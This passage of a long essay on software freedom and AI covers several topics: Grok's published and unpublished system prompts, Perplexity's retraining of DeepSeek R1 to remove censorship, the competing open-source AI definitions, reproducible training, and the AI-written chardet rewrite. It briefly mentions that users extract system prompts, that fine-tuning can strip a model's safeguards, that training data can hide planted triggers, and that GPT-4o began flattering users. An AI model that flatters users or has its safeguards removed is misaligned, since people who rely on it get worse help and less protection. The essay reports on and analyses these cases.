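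Whether xAI acted with impunity is debatable. NPR reports that Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission and that Turkey blocked some access to Grok. Hamilton wants institutions that can hold multinational companies to account, preferably across borders, and the Commission is that kind of institution. The Turkish block is a more awkward example of a check because, as Hamilton recounts, Musk complied in 2023 with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some content on X before an election. A government that can pressure the operator becomes a second master over users unless citizens can hold the government to account as well.

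### Can anyone check the published rules?

One remedy is to publish an assistant's instructions, which leaves the operator in control but makes secret changes harder. xAI published Grok's after the May incident, saying that the public would be able to review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* lists published prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. The prompts are licensed under the AGPL, but this does not bind xAI, which owns them.

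Publishing the prompts did help in July. Reporters could read the "politically incorrect" instruction before the worst posts appeared, and outsiders could later read the wording of xAI's fixes. But xAI blamed the July posts on a line about offending people who are politically correct, and Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI had run unpublished instructions less than two months after promising to show every change.

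xAI may not have meant to hide anything. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said the update had introduced "deprecated code", meaning old code that it no longer intended to use. If so, xAI itself did not know what instructions Grok was following. A company can't publish an accurate record that it doesn't have. Willison found that xAI was copying new prompts to the public site by hand, and suggested publishing them automatically whenever they went into use. That would prevent some mistakes, but it would only be reliable if the automatic system recorded the text that reached the model, including anything that other software added along the way.

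Even an honest copy of a prompt may be incomplete. According to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, xAI writes the prompts mainly in Jinja, a template language, so software may fill in some of the text before the model receives it. The Future of Life Institute's list also includes text that xAI inserts at the start of requests from programmers who use Grok through its API, before any instructions the programmers write themselves.

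Users can ask a model to recite its system prompt, which is roughly how they caught the February change, but this test is unreliable. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not output its prompt. Willison first treated this as a deliberate restriction, then learned that it might be a display fault, and later considered that the text people had extracted might have come from a search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He concluded that it was impossible to tell for sure.

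TiVo used a signature check to make sure its recorders ran software it had approved. Grok's users have no such check on the software running on xAI's servers, so they have to trust xAI or an outside inspector with access to the machines.

OpenAI publishes a different kind of document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance.

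The Model Spec has one advantage over a published prompt, because it states aims that both OpenAI's training and its instructions are supposed to serve. If OpenAI secretly told ChatGPT to argue against users' political views, critics could quote the commitment to honesty and transparency. But a user can't check whether the Model Spec "is what runs". It is a statement of purpose, which a model may fail to meet even if everyone at OpenAI is sincere. GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, for example, though the company did not want it to. Broad values also make failures harder to prove, since reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer showed care, but anyone can see whether a model has broken a rule against raising politics unprompted.

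Like Amazon's promise about Kindle books, xAI's and OpenAI's rules hold only as long as the companies choose to keep them, since each can rewrite its own at any time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind was publishing the system prompts of its most advanced models, and in November it reported the same of three Chinese developers.

Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for answers that have become more political. This check doesn't depend on the company's documents, and it would have caught the May change within hours, though X users did so anyway. An instruction like the one in their experiment would be harder to catch, because it affected only about one conversation in thirty and pushed people in opposite directions. An auditor who looked only for a lean to one side might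 find almost none, and would do better to count how often the subject came up. Auditors might also miss a change that depended on what the assistant remembered about a particular user.

Even a good audit can only reveal the change, and the operator then decides what to do about it. X was investigating Grok again in March 2026 after it produced racist and hateful posts in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). By contrast, people who run an open-weight model themselves can write its system prompt, so they know exactly what it contains and no company can alter it. They still depend on whatever the developer trained into the weights.

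## DeepSeek R1 and the dispute over what makes an AI model free

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model with almost no conditions. People with powerful enough hardware could run R1 where DeepSeek had no access to it. But DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, and the downloaded weights included the effects of that training.

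DeepSeek did not publish the training data. R1 is therefore a useful test of how much control people get from the weights alone.

### How Perplexity retrained R1

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that R1 responded with approved Communist Party messaging when people brought up a censored subject. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction, according to eWeek.

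Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, wanted a version that would answer such questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* describes its method. Human experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise these subjects in several languages. It used the classifier to collect 40,000 prompts from users who had given explicit permission. The company gathered factual answers, fine-tuned R1 on the questions and answers, and called the result R1 1776.

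Perplexity's web page for the model, *R1 1776*, describes how the company tested it. Perplexity compiled more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely a model was to dodge the question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company also checked that R1 1776 was still good at mathematics and reasoning. On the Nvidia question, the new model gave a detailed analysis and mentioned that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

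Perplexity was evaluating its own work, and its tests measured evasion more directly than accuracy. A model that answered every question frankly but got facts wrong, or leaned towards some other government's view, could still do well. The tests might also miss censored subjects the experts had not thought of. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the censorship in R1, reports that R1 1776 lost the restrictions and kept its reasoning ability, but the study's account follows Perplexity's so closely that it adds little independent support.

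### The freedoms Perplexity used

Perplexity ran R1 for its own purposes (freedom 0), changed it (part of freedom 1) and released the changed version to the public (freedom 3). According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity released the new weights under the MIT licence too. Anyone may also share copies of the original (freedom 2). None of this required DeepSeek's training data or permission.

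Few individuals could have done the same, since the job took a team of experts, tens of thousands of prompts and a lot of computing power. But one company did it and everyone else could adopt the result, which is how free-software advocates expect control to work for people who can't program. Someone who finds R1 1776 too American can start again from either version. GPT-4o's users had nothing like this option when OpenAI changed their model. (The same technique can also strip out a model's safeguards against misuse, and then other people may pay for the user's control.)

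R1's users still lack the freedom to study the model. Perplexity drew up its list by asking experts what the Chinese government censors, not by reading R1. If DeepSeek had also trained the model to recommend a particular supplier of computer chips, Perplexity's method would not have revealed that. When Howard Cannon removed the timer from the MIT lab's copy of Scribe, he could at least find it in the executable. People who have only the weights can correct a fault they know about, but they may not know which other faults to look for.

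The Free Software Foundation doubts that fine-tuning is enough even for changing a model. In a February 2025 talk, its speakers said that, as far as they knew, further training could not remove a bias a model had already learned, so users need to be able to retrain it from scratch. They also listed this as an open question. R1 1776 looks like a counterexample, but Perplexity's tests can't confirm that it is one. Fine-tuning may have changed the model's answers on 300 subjects without changing what else it had learned about China.

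### Why weights are not source code

A weights file contains large tables of numbers. A programmer won't find a line about Taiwan to delete in R1's file, because what R1 learned about Taiwan is spread over an enormous number of weights that also affect its answers on other subjects.

A contributor to Debian's *Explain why freedom matters here* gives the example of a program that uses a model to help moderate comments on a website. The model determines what happens to each comment, so it is part of what the software does, even though it may look like mere data. People can hardly analyse it directly and mostly have to give it inputs and watch what comes out.

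Having the weights does make such experiments easier. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative of R1. On some forbidden subjects, the model stopped reasoning as soon as it had begun, then refused to answer. To test whether cutting the reasoning short causes the refusal, the researchers forced the reasoning to end at once on harmless questions that the model would normally answer. It refused only 3 out of 100. They also compared the probabilities that the model would begin its answer with "Sorry" or "Okay", and found that missing reasoning made a refusal somewhat more likely. Interrupted reasoning is therefore a good sign of censorship, but has only a limited effect on whether the model refuses.

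This is an exercise of the freedom to study, but it resembles experimental psychology more than reading a program. Researchers needed a careful experiment to reject one plausible explanation for one behavior. A programmer with the source code of an ordinary program could often find the rule behind a refusal by searching for the text of the error message.

In 2023, someone on the Emacs developers' mailing list asked whether the Free Software Foundation would see models as "just data" or as something closer to executable code. Stallman replied that the precise answer was not crucial, and that developers ought to release models under a free licence because they are "part of the control over the system's behavior". That seems right, and it avoids a rather fruitless argument about categories. It leaves open whether users who have the weights under a free licence, as R1's users do, have everything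 they need.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that they don't. Masayuki Hatta, a researcher at Surugadai University in Japan, lists seven things that jointly fix how a trained model behaves:

1. The training code.
2. The training data, often billions of documents.
3. The settings for the training run, such as how large each adjustment to the weights is.
4. The random numbers that the computers actually drew during training.
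5. The supporting software, down to the exact versions.
6. The hardware, including the type of chip and how the chips were connected.
7. The weights.

The weights are an odd item on this list because the other six items produce them. Hatta includes them because the same weights can give slightly different results on different software. His main point is that no part of the list lets an outsider reconstruct the model, or even confirm that the published weights came from the training process the developer described.

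Copyleft relied on a much simpler relationship, in which a known procedure turns source code into an executable. Version 3 of the GPL presupposes this when it requires anyone who distributes an executable to provide all the source code needed to generate, install, run and modify it. Hatta thinks copyleft's value came from this link, and that a company can now comply with a licence's terms while users get little of the freedom it was meant to protect.

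He goes too far when he says that without these inputs the four freedoms "become unexercisable", because Perplexity exercised most of them. His argument is much stronger about checking a model than about changing one.

### Training a model again to check it

Hatta's remedy comes from reproducible builds, a practice that free-software programmers developed for ordinary programs. When a project publishes the source code of a text editor along with the executable, an attacker who broke into the computer that produced the executable could have added a back door that isn't in the source. A reproducible build makes this detectable because anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical executable, so if theirs differs from the published one, something is wrong. Several free operating systems, including Debian, have put a lot of work into making their programs reproducible.

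To do the same for a model, outsiders would retrain it from the published inputs and check whether they got the same weights. If DeepSeek had published everything and the weights matched, people could be confident that it had not added a secret round of training. They could also search the data for the source of R1's answers about Taiwan.

It is hard to retrain a model and get an exact match. Some of the randomness in training is deliberate, and developers can record and replay it. The rest comes from the hardware. The chips that train models add many numbers in parallel, not always in the same order, and because computers round off results, a different order can give a slightly different total. Hatta cites a 2022 study in which Chen and colleagues dealt with both problems and reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. But a match is not guaranteed on a different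 type of chip or with a different version of the software.

Developers have made more progress on getting a finished model to give the same answer every time. Servers process several people's requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab found that changes in batch size were the main reason a model could give different answers to the same question even with its deliberate randomness turned off. It rewrote the relevant calculations and got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model, with an overhead of about 61.5%. Another team, SGLang, reduced the overhead to about 34%.

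This could help with a problem seen with Grok, whose users cannot tell what is running on xAI's servers. If a company hosted an open-weight model this way and published its full instructions, an auditor could put the same question to the hosted model and a private copy, then compare the answers word for word. A difference would show that the company was running something else. The auditor would need the weights, so outsiders could not use this method to check a closed model such as Grok 4.

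For training, the main obstacle is expense. Hatta admits that full reproducibility of the largest models is "not a meaningful obligation" for most developers at 2026 prices. He would start with small, specialised models, have neutral organisations do the checking, and let them rebuild only samples of a training run. Such rules could still favour big companies, which can best afford to comply, so he wants the requirements to depend on the model's size and purpose.

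A reproducible model is also just as unreadable as any other. And if DeepSeek had openly listed a million pages of propaganda in its training data, R1 would have passed the test and still avoided questions about Taiwan. Knowing where the answers came from would be valuable, but people would still need to fine-tune or retrain the model to change them.

Reproducible builds also lack copyleft's legal force. Copyleft works because an author can sue someone who ignores it, whereas a developer who doesn't want to publish its training data can decline to make its model reproducible. Hatta proposes that AI systems used in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine should have to meet his basic requirements. That might work, but the legal force would come from regulation, and reproducible builds would only provide a way to check compliance.

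### Four answers about training data

The GNU Project defines source code as the form in which people prefer to change a program. For an AI model, people disagree about what that form includes. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the official definition of open source, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The Free Software Foundation released a preliminary statement the same month. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a developer of the free operating system Debian, proposed a stricter rule in Debian's *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a set of labels for different degrees of openness.

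| Proposed by | What the developer must publish besides the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative | Training code and detailed information about the data | Official since October 2024 |
| Free Software Foundation | Free software, plus free training data and the scripts that process it | Preliminary |
| Mo Zhou, for Debian | The original training data and training program | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
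| G7, for "Open Source AI" | Training code, plus the data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible | Non-binding |

R1 meets none of the four, because DeepSeek published neither its training data nor its full training code. The G7 would call it "Open Weights AI", its label for a model that comes with its weights, the code needed to run it and an open-source licence. If the licence restricted commercial use, for example, the label would be "Weights Available AI". The dispute is therefore about developers who publish much more than DeepSeek but keep some or all of their data private.

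When volunteers tested the OSI's definition, five models or model families passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Meta's Llama 2, an early version of Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral all had downloadable weights but failed because they lacked other required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both.

### The case for accepting information about the data

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* starts from how people change a model. Programmers wrote the Linux kernel line by line and change it by editing those lines. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, and AI developers don't necessarily go back to the original data to modify a finished model, as Perplexity's work on R1 shows. On this view, the data is important for studying a model but isn't its source code.

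The OSI's more persuasive argument concerns data that developers can't lawfully or decently publish. Privacy law may let a hospital train a model on its patients' records but forbid it to publish them. Copyright law in some countries allows people to train on a book but not to redistribute it. Communities may restrict how others share Indigenous knowledge. A work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another, so a developer can't promise users everywhere that a collection is free.

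The OSI therefore divides training data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find public data that they aren't allowed to redistribute, and where to get data that third parties supply, whether free or for a fee. If they can't share data at all, they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A second hospital could then assemble records with the same structure from its own patients and train its own version.

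The OSI argues that without this exception, proprietary companies could train on almost anything while open developers would be limited to fully open data, and open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche. It also points out that its original definition never required open-source programs to have reproducible builds, only what people need to make them.

The definition's weak point is who decides what can't be shared. It requires a complete description of the data and lists of what others can obtain. It does not explicitly require developers to share whatever data they lawfully can, although the OSI's explanation of it does. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) also describes the requirement as the complete data, or detailed information when distribution isn't possible, which is stricter than the definition itself.

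The G7's wording closes most of this gap. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft it, acknowledges that the G7 text limits the exception to cases of legal or technical impossibility, while the Initiative's own definition does not. The G7 also has a top label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", for developers who publish everything. This seems an improvement because the label shows users whether the data is available. But a developer would still be the first to judge what the law allows, and the G7 has no way to enforce its labels.

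### The case for requiring the data itself

Some critics reject the OSI's premise. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that for a neural network "the training data is the source code". Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition, agrees and thinks that definition would work well if people applied it to the data.

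The Free Software Foundation doesn't go that far. In the slides for its talk, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz write that the parts of a system that aren't software have "no equivalent of 'source code'". The foundation still concludes that the data should be free, because users should get everything they need to control their computing. This argument is sounder than Schneier's. It doesn't depend on an analogy between data and code, and it holds even if most people change models by fine-tuning, as long as some important changes and most kinds of checking require the data.

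In *Back to basics*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, pabs (2025) makes the related argument that free software is about giving recipients of a work roughly the same access to it as its author has. DeepSeek can look up what R1 learned from, remove part of it and train again, while everyone else can only adjust the trained model. Pabs concedes that full equality is impossible, since few people have enough computing power to train a large model. But people can use the data without retraining the model. An author could search it for her own book, and a researcher could look for text planted to make the model misbehave.

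Bradley Kühn, of the Software Freedom Conservancy, objects mainly to how the OSI reached its decision. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) says the OSI saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, so it fitted the definition to what companies were already releasing. The original open-source definition followed many years of experience with free programs, but in 2024 there were only a few language models to examine, and the companies behind them stood to gain from the label. He thinks the OSI should have published recommendations instead, because it will be very hard to tell a developer later that its model no longer counts as open source.

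A company might save money if it can call a model open source without publishing the data. Hatta notes, for example, that the European Union's AI Act treats openness as a reason to exempt models from some of its rules.

The free-software movement has gained a lot from setting a standard before anything could meet it. Stallman didn't adjust his idea of freedom to suit the operating systems on sale in 1983. But Kühn is less certain about the right standard than about the OSI's mistake. He regards publicly available, freely licensed training data as the ideal, but says he doesn't know whether it is the only way to respect users' rights, and expects the best minds to need at least a decade to work out where the line should be. *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming*, published by his organisation, the Software Freedom Conservancy, likewise describes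 an ideal system rather than a test for existing ones.

Debian's developers came closest to adopting a strict rule. Zhou's proposal would have required Debian to keep models out of "main", the part of its archive that it considers the actual operating system, if they came under a free licence but without their original training data or training program. The proposal did not address whether these models could go in a separate section for nonfree software. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight developers who formally supported it.

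Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, before any vote. Zhou wrote that the community was underprepared, that people with other opinions had not had enough time to write alternatives, and that a vote with so few options would be unconvincing. Another developer, Branden, thanked Zhou for handling the subject well but warned that "the rest of the world is not going to wait for us".

One practical argument against the proposal was the cost of storing the raw data. Debian normally distributes the source code of everything in main, and its mirrors would struggle with a large model's training data. In the same discussion, a supporter of the proposal called for other projects to join in and recalled Debian's part in getting the Qt library released under a free licence in 2000, writing, "There are battles we can win." The comparison is only partly encouraging, because Qt's developers owned their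 code and could change its licence, while the developer of a language model usually doesn't own most of the text it trained on.

### Nonfree but excusable

Privacy is the hardest problem for anyone who insists that training data be published. At the foundation's talk, an audience member asked about a system that detects images of child sexual abuse. It would have to learn from such images, which nobody should publish. The speakers agreed that this was a real dilemma. They said they believed in a strict division between free and nonfree, and hoped a firm standard would do more than an exception to push people toward better solutions.

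The foundation had already considered a similar case in its 2024 statement. It said a developer may have "valid moral reasons" to withhold personal medical data. The foundation would still call the whole application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. The software would have to be free, and users would have to receive the application in a form that lets them train it further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

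In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, a defender of the OSI argues that this brings the two organisations close together. Both accept that data isn't source code in the usual sense and that a developer can have good reasons to keep it private. They would give a hospital much the same practical advice but disagree about what to call its model. The OSI could call it open source, while the FSF would never call it free.

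The foundation's label is more informative. Patients and doctors who rely on that model can't check its training data, however good the reason for withholding it, and they can learn this from the word "nonfree". But the exception is hard to reconcile with Stallman's view that no software is better than nonfree software. He allowed himself to use Unix because it helped him replace Unix. A diagnostic model trained on private records might never have a free replacement, so the exception could be permanent. The foundation is in effect weighing benefits against harms, as Stallman did in his argument from waste, and if it does so for medicine, it is hard to say why it shouldn't for other useful programs.

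The speakers also pointed out that language models are an extreme case. Many smaller machine-learning systems use manageable data that developers can lawfully publish, and the foundation doesn't want to lower its standard for all of them just because the standard is hard to meet for chatbots. This is a fair reply to the OSI's warning about a tiny niche, at least for people who don't need a large language model.

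In February 2025 the speakers said that finishing the criteria would not take years. In an April 2026 blog post against licences that forbid harmful uses, the foundation's licensing manager again said that users need the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code of the software. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the post. The foundation does not appear to have published final criteria since then.

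### A demand for freedom instead of money

In March 2026, the foundation applied the same list to Anthropic, the American company that makes the assistant Claude. Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading books from two pirate archives to train its models. According to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*, the court ruled that training on the books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission, but left the legality of the downloads for a trial. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

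One of the books was apparently *Free as in Freedom*, the original version of Sam Williams's biography of Stallman. The foundation holds a copyright in it and had published it under the GNU Free Documentation License, which lets people use the work for any purpose without payment. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes a post in which the foundation says Anthropic should share "complete training inputs with every user", together with the model, its training settings and its source code. The foundation says it "would certainly request user freedom as compensation" if it took part in such a lawsuit and the court found a violation.

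The foundation only described what it would ask for in a lawsuit it had not joined, although Slashdot's headline calls this a threat. Its legal position also looks fairly weak. If training on a book is fair use, Anthropic doesn't need a licence to do it, so the licence's conditions can't oblige the company to publish a model. A claim about the downloads would be different, but it is far from obvious that a court would order a company to release a model worth billions over one book that the publisher already lets people copy for free.

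The demand also conflicts with other people's rights. Most of the books in those archives belong to authors who never agreed to free distribution, and Anthropic could not lawfully give all of them to every Claude user. It could publish the weights, settings and code without distributing the books themselves. Under the G7's rule, it could then describe the books it may not share, but the foundation's list has no such exception.

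As a statement of principle, the demand is consistent with everything the movement has argued since the MIT printer incident. Money would compensate the copyright holder but give Claude's users no more control over it.

### The cost of insisting on the weights

People who insist on having the weights may have to accept a weaker model. Lee and colleagues studied forum posts about local models and found that the better performance of closed models was one of the main deterrents. Those posts end in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, so they can't show how large the gap is now.

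For many jobs, a somewhat weaker model is only a small disadvantage. Someone who wants help with letters or a household budget probably doesn't need the best model, and a copy of an open-weight model can't be withdrawn the way GPT-4o was. The disadvantage is greater for a programmer or researcher whose competitors use the strongest closed models.

Users who follow the Free Software Foundation and also insist on the training data have far fewer models to choose from. Stallman told Hall in August 2026 that he thought one language model might qualify, but he did not name it.

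The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies that pay for the training and then give the weights away. The MIT licence lets people keep and change the copies of R1 they already have, but it doesn't oblige DeepSeek to publish its next model. This problem was milder for ordinary free software, because volunteers who had a program's source code could continue its development after a company stopped developing it. People with R1's weights can continue fine-tuning it, but they would need their own training data and a great deal of computing power to build a successor that keeps up with closed models.

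## Chardet: whether AI coding tools give users control

Few of R1's users could have retrained it themselves. Similarly, most users of ordinary free software can't modify it themselves, because they can't program. Probably the oldest practical objection to the movement is that permission to change a program seems of little use to somebody who can't read its source code. Free-software advocates reply that such people can rely on a community or pay a programmer.

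That reply works well for complaints that many people share. If a popular free web browser started tracking its users, somebody would remove the tracking and other users could adopt the repaired version. The reply works much less well for a need that only one person has. Suppose a piano teacher wants her free calendar program to skip lessons whenever the local schools are closed. Nobody else is likely to write this for her, and hiring a programmer might cost more than she earns in a month. She has the same legal freedom to change the program as a programmer does, but she gets much less out of it.

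### Maffulli's "second liberation"

Stefano Maffulli, who headed the Open Source Initiative when it published its definition of open-source AI, thinks coding assistants solve this problem. In All Things Open's *AI is the final frontier of Copyleft*, he concludes that "Claude is more liberating than the GNU GPL." An assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code takes instructions in plain language, edits a program's files, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Maffulli calls the right to fix a bug "a hollow freedom" for people without a programmer's knowledge. He says that starting your own version of an abandoned program used to take thousands of dollars or years of study. Now a user can tell an assistant what to change, without waiting for the maintainer to agree.

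Maffulli seems right about people like the piano teacher, but the comparison with the GPL is odd. A free licence gives her the calendar's source code and permission to change it, and the assistant helps her use them. If the calendar were proprietary, the assistant would have to work from the executable or build a replacement from scratch, and the calendar's licence might forbid her from changing it.

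She would also have trouble checking the result. She could see whether the calendar now skips the school holidays, but she might not notice that the change also deletes old appointments. Maffulli concedes in a postscript that AI-generated code may not hold up over time. In another postscript, he says it would be "a lot better" if the assistants were themselves open-source AI.

### How Blanchard replaced chardet

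One of Maffulli's examples is chardet, a library for the Python programming language. Computers store text as numbers, and different encodings use different numbers for the same character. Chardet guesses which encoding a text uses, and a wrong guess can turn an accented name into gibberish.

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). The LGPL, a milder form of copyleft, lets proprietary programs use a library but requires changed versions of the library to keep the same licence. Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* credits Blanchard with nearly 700 changes to the code and the next most active contributor with 48.

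Blanchard had wanted a different licence for years. Python comes with a standard library of modules, but LGPL code can't go into it. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard's complaint from 2021 that he would have changed the licence if he could, but chardet was based on LGPL code.

Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence on 2 March 2026, according to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*. Claude had written the code, which Hatta says took about five working days. The new version kept the old name and interface, so other programs could switch to it without changes. According to release notes cited by a reader of Corbet's article, it ran 30 times as fast as version 6 and was 98.1% accurate on the project's own tests, up from 88.2%.

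*Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Blanchard's description of his method. Blanchard first used Claude to write a design document based on his requirements. He then started in an empty repository without access to the old source code, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and reviewed and tested every part.

Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected in his first public statement in more than a decade. He said the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they had had "ample exposure" to the original code, and that using "a fancy code generator" did not give them any extra rights.

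Whoever is right about the licence, chardet is weaker evidence for Maffulli's claim than it first appears. Blanchard had maintained the library for over a decade and could judge each design decision and test result. His rewrite is good evidence that an assistant can save an expert a lot of time, but much weaker evidence of what the piano teacher could do.

### Is the new version a copy?

Pilgrim's objection refers to a "clean room", the traditional way to imitate a program without copying it. When Compaq cloned the start-up software of IBM's personal computer in 1982, one team studied the original and wrote a specification, and another team wrote new code from that specification. Blanchard admitted that he had not kept the two roles apart. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code doesn't derive from the old, and that he could measure directly whether his did.

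He used JPlag, a program that detects plagiarism in source code. The highest similarity between version 7.0.0 and the release before it was 1.29%, and between 7.0.0 and version 1.1 it was 0.64%. When he compared other releases with one another, the results were mostly between 80% and 93%.

These numbers make it very unlikely that Claude reproduced large parts of the old code, but the new version could still derive from it. As Corbet points out, a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would also score very low, and most people would still say it derived from the original. Willison found in the project's plans that Claude consulted one of the old files, a list of encodings and their properties. Anthropic also very probably trained Claude on chardet, which has been public for twenty years, though outsiders can't confirm this without the training data.

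In late March, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring the new version of chardet to carry the LGPL, because as far as he knew nobody had identified any protected material that survived from the old one. He stressed that this was not legal advice, though his work on the licence gives his opinion some weight. He also said he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. Willison leans the same way as Fontana but finds the arguments on both sides credible. When Hatta wrote in June 2026, nobody had taken the matter to court.

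Some of the anger was about the rewrite keeping the chardet name. ShiftMag argues that Blanchard should have released it as a separate project, and Corbet thinks a new module called something like "detectchar" would have bothered far fewer people. But anyone who prefers the old chardet can keep using and developing it under the LGPL.

Version 7 is also still free software, but people who receive chardet as part of another product may lose access to its source code. A company can now improve chardet and put it in a closed product without giving customers the improved library's source code. The LGPL would have required the company to provide it.

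### When rewriting is cheaper than complying

Blanchard wanted more Python programmers to be able to use chardet, and he published everything he made. A company could use the same method to keep its own work secret. As Hatta describes it, the company would give an AI assistant the source code of a copyleft library, ask for a program that does the same job, perhaps revise the style a few times, and sell the result under any terms it liked. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses an idea, not the idea or the function, so a rewrite with almost no text in common would be fairly hard to challenge. Hatta cautions that courts can still find infringement in similar structure, and that American law is unsettled on where function ends and expression begins. Even with a good case, few volunteer maintainers could afford to sue a large company.

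Hatta argues that copyleft always depended on rewriting being expensive. Suppose a company has improved a copyleft library and would lose an advantage worth $100,000 by publishing the improvements. It will publish if writing a replacement would take two engineers a year, but not if it would take one engineer and an AI assistant a week. Hatta thinks replacing a small library already costs much less than complying with its license, and he expects copyleft to keep protecting only the very largest systems.

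Copyleft has a second weakness when AI writes the code. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that software not covered by copyright is in the public domain, so nobody can attach licence terms to it. If courts decide that copyright does not cover Claude's output, Blanchard's MIT licence may have no force over much of chardet. He would lose little, because the MIT licence imposes almost no conditions, but a project that relied on copyleft to protect its AI-written code would lose that protection.

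Free-software advocates can hardly object to rewriting as such, since GNU imitates Unix and Stallman had earlier imitated Symbolics' features. AI also makes this kind of work much easier for people who want to replace proprietary programs. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas announced that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to make free replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, reports that the project describes them as clean-room versions, built from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's programs behave. He adds that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote.

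Thomas calls the programs "super early alpha", and Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* notes that they only partially reproduce Adobe's features. The article also describes REA, a tool that lets AI agents examine an application without its source code and build their own version of a feature they find in it. Withholding source code, as Xerox did with its printer software, is less effective if an assistant can use such a tool to study the executable in an afternoon.

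So it is hard to say whether users gain or lose overall. They may get fewer improvements back from companies, but they may also get free replacements for programs that were too expensive to imitate. Companies have a lasting advantage because an assistant can read a free program's source code, while outsiders can study only the behaviour of a program on a company's server. Corbet suggests that the end of copyleft could, ironically, serve its real goal, the end of copyright. But even without copyright, a company could keep its programs on its own servers.

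Asahi Linux, a project that makes Linux run on Apple's recent computers, has responded by adopting copyleft. It used to publish most of its code under the MIT licence, but in November 2026 it announced that it was moving everything to version 2 or later of the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the project's complaint that people had taken unfinished code from developers' personal copies and either published it without credit or "lazily rewritten" it with a language model to hide where it came from.

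The GPL will make copying easier to spot, because people who copy the code will have to publish their own source, but it is unlikely to stop a thorough rewrite. Asahi's statement that the MIT licence allowed all this looks too generous to the copiers, because that licence requires anyone who copies a substantial part of a program to keep the copyright notice. The change also creates a problem for other free-software projects. OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers prefer permissive licences, relies on Asahi's start-up program to run on Apple's machines, and BSD developers have criticised the decision.

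### Depending on the assistant's operator

Hatta accepts that assistants make it easier to change software. He replies to Maffulli that when the assistant runs on a company's server, users come to depend on the assistant's operator instead of the program's maintainer. The operator can withdraw the service, record people's code, refuse certain changes or secretly alter what the assistant produces.

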